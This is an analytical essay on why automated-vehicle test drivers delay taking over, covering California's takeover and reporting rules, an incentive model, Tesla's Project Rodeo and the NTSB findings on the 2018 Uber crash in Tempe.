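# Why test drivers delay taking over automated vehicles, and how takeover rules and reporting duties respond

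## What a test driver does and which vehicles the rules cover

Companies that develop automated vehicles have to test them on public roads while the vehicles still make mistakes. In the first stage of testing, a trained test driver, also called a safety driver, sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and takes over when the system fails.

In an ordinary moment of such a test, the vehicle is driving itself down a city street at 25 miles an hour and approaching a cyclist who is moving out to pass a parked van. The vehicle has not slowed yet, and the test driver, with a foot over the brake, cannot tell whether the system has missed the cyclist or has detected her and will brake in the next second. Braking now would keep her safe, but it would also end the chance to learn what the vehicle was about to do, and it might put an event on the company's record with the regulator.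 Waiting one second would settle the question, but the vehicle would travel about 37 feet in that time, leaving the driver that much less room to brake if the system has missed her.

### Why road tests use a human fallback

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for testing automated vehicles. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules it adopted in 2026, requires companies to test under controlled conditions before they test on public roads. Those conditions must simulate the intended roads as closely as practicable. But a test track includes only the situations that someone thought to stage, and companies test on public roads in large part to encounter the others. Vehicles therefore begin road testing with faults that nobody has found yet.

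When one of those faults appears, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions it can handle, either a person takes over driving or the vehicle comes to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition. Engineers call this response the fallback. A mature system can make that stop itself, but a prototype may not do so reliably. Worse, it may not detect that anything has gone wrong. A person in the driver's seat can compensate for both problems if they notice in time.

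In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explained the 2025 draft rules, the California DMV called safety drivers critical to safe operation at this stage. A company testing with a driver may use any public road in California, the department noted, while a company testing without one must keep to a specific operational design domain. This domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the company built the system. The test driver is therefore the main safeguard on roads where the company has not yet had to show that its system can handle them.

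Companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

Most companies with permits to test automated vehicles still need a test driver on board. According to *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a report by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), 30 companies held the permit for testing with a safety driver in June 2025, six held the permit for driverless testing, and three could deploy commercially. At least 21 of the 30 therefore held only the first permit. Test mileage fell from 9.1 million autonomous miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in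 2024, but those totals include driverless tests, and SFCTA attributed the drop mostly to Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the city, moving its vehicles from testing into commercial service.

### What the driver does during a shift

During a shift, the vehicle can switch back and forth between autonomous mode, in which the system drives and the test driver supervises, and conventional mode, in which the test driver drives. The California DMV requires the test driver to obey traffic law in both modes, except where the safety of people in or around the vehicle demands otherwise. On a plain reading, a test driver who does nothing while the vehicle runs a red light cannot put all the blame on the software.

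California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the adopted text, lists three things for a supervising driver to monitor: what is happening around the vehicle, how its steering and brakes are responding, and how the automated system is reacting to its surroundings. In the scene with the cyclist, the driver can see her and can feel that the brakes have not come on, but cannot tell whether the system has detected her and is about to act. The decision to take over depends on that third item.

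Failures of this kind often come without a warning. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studied one in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the vehicle followed a path towards a side collision with a motorcycle, and no alert sounded. A second motorcycle posed no danger, and the researchers varied the position of the dangerous one so that participants could not learn where to look. They told participants to step in when the automation behaved unsafely, and if a participant did not act in time, the vehicle hit the motorcycle. The experiment imitated a driver-assistance system, but a test driver has a similar task and must judge from the vehicle's movement alone whether it has detected what the driver sees. The participants' task was easier in one respect, because a failure came in every automated trial, whereas a test driver may supervise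 for hours before anything happens.

The DMV requires test drivers to have held a valid licence for the three years before the application, to have no more than one violation point at the time of application, and to have no record of being at fault in a crash that hurt or killed someone. They must also have no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years. The company must enrol its drivers in a state programme that notifies employers of changes to a driving record, and must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies. Drivers of heavy trucks must also keep to the limits on working hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing.

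The company runs the training and sends the California DMV an outline of the course. The course must include behind-the-wheel instruction from someone experienced with the system, covering what the system can and cannot do, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The DMV also wants the training to match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology. This is sensible, since an early prototype and a nearly finished system fail in different ways, and the nearly finished one may be harder to watch because it gives the driver so little to do. The test driver must also be an employee, contractor or designee of the company testing the system.

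### The basic terms

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip. An automated driving system is designed to do this whole task on a sustained basis, at least within set conditions. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but the human remains the driver and must supervise throughout.

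A takeover is the moment when the test driver resumes driving by steering, braking or switching the system off. A disengagement is any end of automated driving, including takeovers, cases where the system itself hands control back, and routine changes such as a driver switching to manual at the end of a test route. A reportable event is one that a rule requires the company to report to the regulator, and not every disengagement is reportable. People who discuss test results often use "takeover", "disengagement" and "failure" interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about the published numbers. The driver who brakes for the cyclist has taken over and caused a disengagement, but the system may or may not have failed.

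### Where driver assistance ends and the testing rules begin

California takes its categories from J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International. J3016 sorts driving automation into numbered levels, four of which are relevant here.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does in the finished product | Do California's testing rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
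| 2 (driver assistance) | Steers and controls speed | Supervises throughout and remains the driver | No |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task and its own fallback within set conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold | Yes |
| 5 | Does the whole driving task and its own fallback wherever a person could drive | Nothing | Yes |

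The third column describes the product that the company hopes to finish, and it does not apply during a test. The test driver of a Level 4 prototype must supervise the whole drive, just as the driver of a Level 2 car must. If the law classified vehicles by what the human does, every vehicle with a test driver would count as driver assistance, and the rules for testing with a driver would not apply to any vehicle.

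Under the California DMV rules, having a person monitor the vehicle and provide the fallback does not change the vehicle's class. A vehicle counts as autonomous if it is capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 operation or if its makers designed it with that goal, so the rules cover an unreliable prototype if the company is trying to build such a vehicle. However, the sentence before the one about design goals describes an autonomous vehicle as one "capable of operating without" active human control or monitoring, and does not mention goals. A company with a very immature system might argue that its vehicle is not capable of this. The argument looks weak given the rest of the definition, but another jurisdiction borrowing the text would do well to include the design goal in both sentences.

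A test based on goals has a weakness, because the company knows its goals better than the regulator does and also writes the product description. So the DMV may rely on any relevant information to decide how to class a vehicle, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and media sources. The older rules expressly excluded driver-assistance systems that could not do the driving task without a person's constant control or active monitoring, but California DMV (2025) struck that sentence out of the draft. Driver assistance is still outside the testing rules, which cover only Levels 3 to 5, but a company can no longer cite the old exclusion on the grounds that a driver is monitoring its system.

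When a company's cars are close to counting as autonomous, their classification affects how much it must disclose. In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering how to classify Full Self-Driving, which the company presented as driver assistance that needed "a fully attentive driver". The department cited recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, open federal investigations and the views of outside experts. *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (Shekhawat and Kalia, 2022) reported that if the DMV had decided the cars were autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose all their crashes on public roads, even those under manual control. Data on disengagements would also have become public. The people supervising the software included beta users, who posted videos when one version repeatedly warned of collisions with no danger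 ahead.

There is still a decent case for drawing the line at Level 3. Driver assistance is common in ordinary cars, and requiring a permit for every test of a lane-keeping function would overwhelm the regulator for little gain. But the cyclist's safety depends on whether the person in the seat catches the failure, whichever side of the line the system falls on. If a company classes its system as driver assistance and that classification stands, its employees can do nearly the same work on the same streets without meeting the DMV's test-driver qualifications and training requirements, and the company doesn't have to send the DMV reports of system failures.

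### Two duties that meet in one decision

If the rules cover a vehicle, its test driver must be ready to take over at any moment and must do so when safety requires it. The company must also report certain events to the DMV.

Until 2026, the second duty was to file a yearly report of disengagements. The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 replace that report with a monthly report of system failures, which covers takeovers made in response to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably.

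The duty to take over protects people on the road today, and the duty to report lets the regulator find out how well the system works before it runs without a test driver. Each is reasonable on its own, but a driver who brakes can fulfil the first and trigger the second. Suppose the driver brakes for the cyclist and the company concludes that the system had failed to detect her. That takeover goes into the monthly report. It also counts if the company later applies for a driverless testing permit, because California DMV requires applicants to state how many system failures occurred in the previous year and what caused them. The company wants that number to be low, and it employs or engages the driver who decides whether to brake.

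Even an honest driver may hold off out of curiosity about what the vehicle will do, because it slowed down by itself the last three times, or because a supervisor has complained about unnecessary interventions. Any of these can lead to a late takeover, one that comes after a careful driver would have acted. Inattention also causes late takeovers, and an investigator could not tell from the brake pedal record alone whether the driver was waiting or looking elsewhere.

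## Working out when a driver gains by waiting

A driver who deliberately takes over late may be trying to keep an event from being recorded, to see how the system handles the situation, or to avoid a supervisor's complaint that the takeover came too soon. Different people benefit in each case, and a rule that penalizes the driver does little to prevent a delay that the employer wants.

### Who gains from a delay

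A clean record mainly benefits the employer. Companies had reason to care how their numbers looked, because California's disengagement reports were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, according to Claims Journal (2020). The *California Code of Regulations* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode, either because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the driver to take control at once. If the driver did not intervene and the vehicle narrowly passed the cyclist without a deactivation, the company had nothing to report.

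Avoiding a single disengagement could visibly improve a company's average. In 2019 the developer Zoox drove a little over 60,000 autonomous miles in California and had about one disengagement every 1,700 miles, or roughly 35 in the year. One fewer would have improved its average by about 3%. The driver who waited would not have benefited directly, and would have wanted the improvement only if the employer passed on the pressure to achieve it.

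Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving developer Aurora, told an interviewer that judging companies by their disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to take over. The measure applied to his own company, so he had an interest in discrediting it, and he was imagining what drivers would think rather than describing an actual case. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer quoted in the same article, found some of the industry's objections to the reports disingenuous. But the incentive follows from the definition of a disengagement, whatever Urmson's motives. His remark does not show whether companies acted on it.

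Waiting to see how the system copes is harder to condemn, since the test is meant to find that out. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. One said that the company wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers" so that it could learn how the vehicle reacted. Another driver, whose company put test safety first, was told to take over promptly and not to probe the car's limits.

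The employer gets most of the benefit here too, in the form of data, but the driver gets some. One interviewee admitted to letting the car carry on when it behaved strangely on an empty road, purely out of curiosity and knowing it was wrong. Learning is a more respectable reason to wait. Many of the drivers said that they learned the car's limits better by trial and error than in the classroom, and each software update forced them to start learning again, often with only a rough idea from the engineers of what had changed. Waiting may therefore help a driver supervise the car better later.

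Under the industry's own guidance, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a test driver's sole responsibility is to keep the vehicle safe while the system is driving. But the drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had to balance safety against the quality of the data that their takeovers produced. A company that gives its drivers both jobs is asking them, at least implicitly, to wait sometimes before taking over.

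Avoiding a supervisor's complaint benefits the driver directly. The employer gains only if the early takeovers were wasting test time, and many will look as if they were. According to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, companies tell their safety drivers to disengage whenever they have a safety concern, and often there turns out to have been no problem. The supervisor reviews the recording knowing how things turned out, which the driver did not. If waiting would have led to a crash one time in 1,000, then 999 of 1,000 takeovers will look unnecessary afterwards, though all 1,000 may have been right. Complaints based on hindsight teach drivers to wait, and they are also the easiest way for an employer's interest in the record or the data to influence the driver.

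### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic shows how these pressures combine. The model below is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. The driver takes over when

pL + qF > c

where:

- p is the crash probability that waiting adds;
- L is the loss that the driver would bear in a crash, including injury, dismissal and legal trouble;
- q is the chance that somebody detects a late takeover;
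- F is the penalty for a late takeover;
- c is the driver's personal cost of taking over, such as a complaint, a mark against the team's numbers or an unsatisfied curiosity.

The left side is what the driver can expect to lose by waiting, and the right side is what the driver loses by acting.

Suppose waiting adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash (p = 0.001). The driver would lose 50,000 in a crash and 100 by taking over, and there is no penalty for lateness. The expected loss from waiting is 0.001 × 50,000 = 50, which is less than 100, so the driver waits.

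A crash also harms the cyclist, her family, the other road users and the company. If the total loss is 1,000,000, the expected loss from waiting is 1,000, and the driver should have taken over. This comparison slightly overstates the case for waiting, because it counts the driver's whole 100 as a loss to society, and a supervisor's irritation should hardly count in full.

With the same numbers, this driver, if left alone, takes over only when waiting adds more than a one-in-500 chance of a crash (100 ÷ 50,000). If everyone's losses are counted, the driver should take over once the added chance exceeds one in 10,000 (100 ÷ 1,000,000). When the added risk is between those two thresholds, waiting benefits the driver but harms the public.

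One solution is to penalise late takeovers. If the chance of detection is one in ten and the penalty is 1,000, the expected penalty, qF, is 100. This raises the expected cost of waiting to 150, so the driver takes over. The expected penalty must exceed 50 to change the driver's decision, so with F = 1,000 the chance of detection must exceed one in 20.

The other fix is to reduce what the driver loses by taking over. If the employer stops complaining about early takeovers and c falls from 100 to 20, the driver takes over because 50 is more than 20, and nobody needs to be punished. Aurora had such a practice, which *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) calls "policy disengagements". Drivers took over before any situation that the company had not yet taught the system to handle. These situations once included unprotected left turns. A driver following such a policy has nothing to justify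 to a supervisor, and the company loses little information because it already knows that the system can't make the turn.

Lowering c closes only part of the gap, however. At c = 20, the driver acts once the added risk exceeds one in 2,500, while the public would want action at a lower risk. A policy of planned takeovers also covers only situations the company has thought of. Taking over for the cyclist passing the van may be what Urmson called a "reactionary" disengagement, where the driver steps in because something looks unsafe or because they dislike how the vehicle is driving.

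A regulator could also raise L. In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, the blogger brad (2019) argued that the reports push companies towards unsafe conduct, and in the comments he proposed making crashes by automated vehicles cost two or three times as much as the same crash by a negligent human. If that multiplier reached the driver in full, doubling would raise the expected cost of waiting to 100, the same as the cost of taking over, and tripling would raise it to 150, making it better to take over. But the surcharge would fall on the company, so it would affect what drivers do only if it first changed what the company tells them.

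Penalties that apply only after a crash are also weak because the driver weights them by the tiny probability p. Eight of the drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for accidents. At p = 0.001, a penalty of 1,000 adds 1 to the expected loss from waiting if it follows only a crash, but 100 if it follows one late takeover in ten.

### Why the two duties need each other

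Each duty changes a different term in the calculation. A duty to take over introduces F, because the driver can now breach a standard even if nobody gets hurt. Records that reveal lateness introduce q. A duty to report takeovers, however, can raise c, because braking now creates an event that the company would prefer not to have.

The table adds a reporting duty that raises c by 30, which is an invented figure like the others. The crash risk and the driver's own loss stay the same, and the penalty is still 1,000 wherever there is a duty to take over.

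| Rules in force | Expected cost of waiting (pL + qF) | Cost of taking over (c) | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither duty | 50 | 100 | Waits |
| Reporting duty alone | 50 | 130 | Waits |
| Takeover duty alone, lateness hard to detect (q = 0.01) | 60 | 100 | Waits |
| Both duties, lateness hard to detect (q = 0.01) | 60 | 130 | Waits |
| Both duties, records that reveal lateness (q = 0.1) | 150 | 130 | Takes over |

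A reporting duty on its own makes matters worse because it leads the driver to wait in more situations. The driver waits in both of the first two rows, but the threshold for taking over rises from a one-in-500 risk to about one in 385. The regulator also learns less than it hoped, because failures go unreported when the driver doesn't take over.

A takeover duty on its own requires the right behavior but does almost nothing to deter delay. If nobody outside the vehicle can tell that the driver was late, the penalty of 1,000 amounts to an expected penalty of only 10. The regulator will learn of the breach mainly after a crash, and it gets no regular information about how often the system fails.

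With good records, the takeover duty works even without a duty to report. At q = 0.1, the driver faces 150 for waiting and 100 for taking over, and so takes over. The reason to pair the two duties is that the regulator needs reports for its own purpose, and once it requires them, it has to offset the reluctance they create. In this example, the offset works as long as reporting adds less than 50 to the driver's figure for taking over. If it adds 60, that figure rises to 160, against 150 for waiting, and the driver waits.

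The value of q also depends on who can see the records. An employer that benefits from delay may have excellent logs but no wish to search them for late takeovers, which leaves q close to zero in practice. The same employer can cancel out a penalty by raising c, and the driver then faces punishment either way. Some Chinese safety drivers have described something like this. One told Chu and colleagues that a driver who takes over just before an accident may be responsible for being involved in it, and that one who does not take over has failed in the job and is responsible anyway.

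Reports that begin with a takeover omit the most successful delays, in which the driver waits, the vehicle recovers and no takeover happens. Detecting these delays requires records of the vehicle's motion and surroundings, kept whether or not the driver touches the controls.

California's switch to system failure reports fits this reasoning up to a point. The California DMV said that it wanted the data to reflect the system's performance rather than "conservative safety practices", so a purely precautionary takeover should no longer count against the company. But the driver has to decide before anyone knows whether the system has failed. If one takeover in three were a reportable system failure, the reporting burden in the example would fall from 30 to an expected 10. This is an improvement, but the remaining 10 comes entirely from cases in which the system was failing, when delay is most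 dangerous.

### How much time there is to wait

In the model, p is a single number, but the risk rises quickly while the driver hesitates. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles an hour) towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead. Suppose also that the driver needs 0.8 seconds to react after deciding to brake, and that hard braking then slows the vehicle by 7 metres per second every second.

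The vehicle travels 15 × 0.8 = 12 metres during the reaction time. Its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 225 ÷ 14 ≈ 16.1 metres. Together these take up 28.1 of the 45 metres, leaving 16.9 metres. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds, which is the longest the driver can wait and still stop in time.

If the driver waits 1.5 seconds, the vehicle travels 22.5 metres during the wait and another 12 during the reaction, which leaves 10.5 metres for braking. The square of the impact speed is 225 − 2 × 7 × 10.5 = 78, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 8.8 metres per second, or 20 miles an hour. This wait is less than four-tenths of a second over the limit. With a wait of 2.2 seconds, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at full speed, before the brakes could slow it.

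The assumed reaction time of 0.8 seconds is close to what companies reported for their own drivers. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds from several analyses of the California reports for 2015 to 2017. The DMV counted that time from when an alert told the driver of a technology failure, but there is no alert in the cases that matter most here. A driver who is deliberately waiting is at least watching the obstacle, so 0.8 seconds may be fair. If noticing and reacting take 1.5 seconds, the time to spare shrinks from 1.1 seconds to about 0.4.

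*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) reports that companies had to supply these reaction times only in the early versions of the annual report. The times would have been a poor test of deliberate delay anyway, because timing that starts with an alert can't measure how long a driver watched a failure develop when there was no alert.

Braking force is more informative. In the example, a driver who acts at once has 33 metres to stop and needs to slow by 3.4 metres per second every second. A driver who waits one second has 18 metres and needs to slow by about 6.3, almost twice as much. Both vehicles stop short of the obstacle, but someone with the vehicle's speed, its braking and the position of the obstacle could work out that the second takeover came late, and that sort of record raises q.

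### Lateness that nobody chose

A driver who is looking at a phone when the vehicle fails to detect the cyclist isn't deciding whether to take over. The model assumes that the driver has noticed the hazard and has some idea of the risk. Neither is true of this driver, so cutting c makes no difference at that moment. A penalty can help earlier, by giving the driver a reason to put the phone away at the start of the shift, but it can't keep a bored person alert for hours.

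Misplaced trust is a different problem, and correcting it means giving the driver a better estimate of p. The trusting driver is watching the vehicle's path and sees the cyclist, but expects the vehicle to brake. Suppose this driver puts the added risk at one in 10,000 when it is really one in 1,000. The expected loss from waiting then seems to be 5 instead of 50, so waiting looks better even after the employer has cut the cost of taking over to 20. The threat of a penalty won't do much either, because a driver who thinks the vehicle is about to brake doesn't expect anyone to call the takeover late.

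In its fatigue risk management framework, Waymo traces its concern with complacency to a testing programme in 2012 and 2013. Google employees who had not helped to develop the system supervised it on freeways after two hours of training on its capabilities and limits. Footage from inside the vehicles showed complacency even though the employees knew that the company was monitoring them, which suggests that a high q in the model was not enough to prevent it.

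The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium proposes remedies that suit this kind of lateness. It recommends that companies select people who expect the system to fail and teach them the strengths and weaknesses of each type of sensor, so that their trust matches what the vehicle can do. It also recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety. The consortium acknowledges that vigilance gets harder as failures become rare, which is an argument for keeping the second person later in the programme as well.

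The Chinese interviews suggest that inattention need not be the norm. Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising took much more attention than driving, and few reported that their attention faded. They worked on busy city streets, usually for no more than an hour at a time. But they were describing their own diligence in a job they could lose, and Chu and colleagues accept that some may have been reluctant to admit lapses. I put more weight on the working conditions, which other companies can copy, than on the drivers' assurances.

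Footage from a cabin camera can only partly show an investigator why a driver took over late. If the driver's eyes were off the road, the cause was probably inattention, and the next step is to look at shift lengths, breaks and crew size. If the driver was watching the cyclist the whole time, the cause was either deliberate delay or misplaced trust in the software, and the footage may look identical in both cases. The investigator then has to look at what the company told its drivers about early takeovers and about the current version of the software.

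### Where the model breaks down

Drivers don't calculate expected losses in the second before a possible crash. The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed said they acted on instinct in dangerous moments and ignored the company's guidelines. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control themselves in a risky situation, even if the system's decision might be right.

Professional norms can also outweigh a financial incentive. Some of the Chinese companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if no human had interfered. A driver who cared only about blame would therefore leave the controls alone once a crash looked likely. The interviewees said they would take over regardless, in some cases even if it was too late to help. They were predicting their own behavior, and one driver added that he could not speak for his colleagues, but their answers are evidence against the idea that test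 drivers wait whenever they would gain by it.

The incentive still deserves attention because, according to the same interviews, company guidance had more influence on drivers in low-risk, non-emergency situations. Most drivers adjusted their takeovers in those situations to what the employer wanted. The first second of the stopping example looks like one of them, because the vehicle is moving normally, the obstacle is 45 metres away and nothing has gone wrong yet. By the time the driver is alarmed enough to act, the spare 1.1 seconds may have gone.

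Fear of injury is also uneven, giving the driver a much stronger reason to brake for a stationary truck than for a cyclist, because hitting a cyclist is unlikely to injure the driver. L is therefore smallest, relative to the total loss, when the person at risk is outside the vehicle and unprotected. In those cases, braking depends more on conscience and professional pride, which vary from one driver to the next.

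The model also leaves out the risk of taking over. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a hurried turn of the wheel can put the vehicle into another lane. So p has to be the risk of waiting minus the risk of taking over, and it will sometimes be negative because taking over is riskier. A rule that punished every delay would push drivers to take over even in those cases, so the penalty should depend on what a careful driver would have done, not just on how long this driver waited.

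## Judging the evidence that drivers were led to wait

Tesla test drivers have said that the company trained them to take over as late as possible so that engineers could see what the software would do. Their accounts are the best evidence that an employer led its drivers to wait. Investigators know far more about the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but the test driver in that Uber vehicle was looking down towards her phone and had not chosen to wait. There is less evidence that drivers waited to protect their company's numbers, and most of it is indirect.

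### Tesla's Project Rodeo

In October 2024 Business Insider published an investigation of Project Rodeo, a Tesla programme for testing Full Self-Driving and Autopilot on public roads. According to Braga (2024), in *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, the reporters spoke to 12 people from California, Florida and Texas, of whom nine were current or former drivers for the programme and three were engineers from the Autopilot team. Most asked to remain anonymous. Drivers on the "critical intervention" team let the software keep driving after it made a mistake and took over only to prevent a crash.

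According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver*, the account of that training comes from eight drivers. Three had been on the critical-intervention team, and five knew about its work. Drivers and internal documents described cars rolling through red lights, swerving into other lanes and ignoring speed limits while the software was driving. The drivers said they let this happen because supervisors encouraged them to avoid taking over.

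The engineers wanted data on the car's decisions, and a former Autopilot engineer said that if drivers stepped in too early, the team never saw the moment that would explain a decision. Another former engineer compared drivers who took over early to a parent who never lets go of a child's bicycle.

Braga reports that supervisors also told drivers they had taken over too soon, even when the situation had become uncomfortable. Drivers outside the critical-intervention team felt the same pressure, and some believed they had to prolong risky situations, or create them, to keep their jobs. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst who spoke on the record, said that nobody told him outright to break the law but that the implication was strong. He was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard.

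One former driver recalled that, during training, his car came within three feet of a cyclist before he braked. The cyclist jumped off his bike in terror, and the trainer called the late reaction "perfect". With the hard braking assumed in the earlier example, a car can stop within three feet only if it is going about 8 miles an hour or slower. So either the car was moving slowly, its path would have narrowly missed the cyclist, or the driver misjudged the distance. The trainer's praise matters more than the distance, because the driver would have learned from it to brake just as late next time.

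Former employees who talk to reporters may have grievances, and no published vehicle data confirm how late the takeovers were. Neither Braga nor Electrek reports a response from Tesla. But several drivers described the same training, and the engineers gave a reason for it that makes technical sense. One of the Chinese safety drivers discussed earlier also described a similar instruction. It is still unclear how often Tesla drivers waited, for how many seconds, and how senior the managers who approved the practice were.

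These accounts do not show that anyone was avoiding disengagement reports. Tesla presented Full Self-Driving as driver assistance, which California's testing rules do not cover, and some interviewees came from states where those rules don't apply. The engineers also wanted to record the software's mistakes in as much detail as possible, which makes it unlikely that they wanted to hide them.

A company can get some of this data without putting a cyclist at risk. On a closed course, it can observe what a car does when nobody intervenes for a dummy on a bicycle. Waymo has a team that does similar work with dummies in closed environments, according to Electrek.

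Newer reporting adds little. Basenor's *Inside Tesla's 'Project Rodeo' FSD High-Intensity Testing Program* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, describes the critical-intervention team in the present tense and says its drivers deliberately take over later than a typical driver. The post relies on a social-media account and may just repeat the 2024 story, so it is weak evidence that the programme is still running.

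### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from vehicle data, cabin video and phone records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

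| Seconds before impact | Vehicle | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; system predicts no conflict | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | System classifies her as a bicycle and still predicts no conflict | Still looking down |
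| 1.5 | System places her partly in the vehicle's lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | System recognises an emergency but withholds braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated driving ends | Starts to steer left |

The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

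Uber designed the system to withhold braking for one second after detecting an emergency, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The company added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system gave no alert when the pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash when the pause ended, the system would only sound an alert and start to slow down gradually. The test driver was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency.

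The vehicle was about 350 feet (107 metres) from the pedestrian when the radar first detected her. It needed about 44 metres to stop, given the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier stopping example. An attentive driver could therefore have waited roughly three seconds after the detection and still stopped, so the last moment to decide came about 2.4 seconds before impact. NTSB investigators confirmed that nothing blocked the driver's view and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

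The driver was looking down when that moment passed. Someone waiting to see whether the vehicle will brake has to watch both the hazard and the vehicle's response, and she was watching neither. She looked towards the bottom of the console for almost 11 minutes of the trip, or 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

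According to a footnote in the NTSB report, Uber expected drivers to intervene in these emergencies only if a collision was imminent, not because the system had misclassified an object. Even an attentive driver who followed that instruction might have waited too long. But a companion document, NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, describes a broader duty to take over if the vehicle ran a red light, drifted into another lane or made any unsafe manoeuvre. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so a driver could reasonably have been unsure when to act. That ambiguity doesn't explain this crash, because the driver was not watching the road.

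Uber made inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles, and said the tablet had made recording simpler. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the driver and removed a safeguard.

Uber managers also rarely checked the cabin video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although using a phone while operating a vehicle was supposed to lead to dismissal. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of detection and the expected penalty were both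 low.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. These findings support attention checks and a second person in the vehicle. They do not show that drivers delay on purpose, so Tempe is not a good example of the incentive to wait.

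### Pressure inside Uber's test programme

Separate evidence suggests that Uber's managers wanted the technology to look better than it was. Later in 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven people who had worked in the self-driving unit around the time of the crash, and its reporters saw internal emails and meeting notes. The employees said that the unit's leaders feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut the project down, and that they wanted to impress him with a demonstration ride planned for about April 2018.

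A November 2017 product document included a request for engineers to develop measures of passenger experience and a limit of one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They argued that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users and that the test driver would deal with any real threat. One employee pointed out that gentler responses could also make the ride smoother.

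The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the demonstration caused the change. The engineers gave a safety reason at the time, and NTSB also recorded Uber's concern about false alarms. This pressure affected the software and involved no instruction to test drivers to wait. It gave them more reason to act early, because the car was less able to avoid a crash on its own. Khosrowshahi's ride never took place on public roads, so there is no record of how a test driver would have behaved with him on board.

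Uber's measure of progress is more relevant. In a safety report published after the crash, the company acknowledged some of its earlier measures had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explained that Uber, like the rest of the industry, had treated more miles without human help as a sign of a better system. It also said employees might feel pressure not to take control even when they should. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people had been eligible and it had since ended the bonuses.

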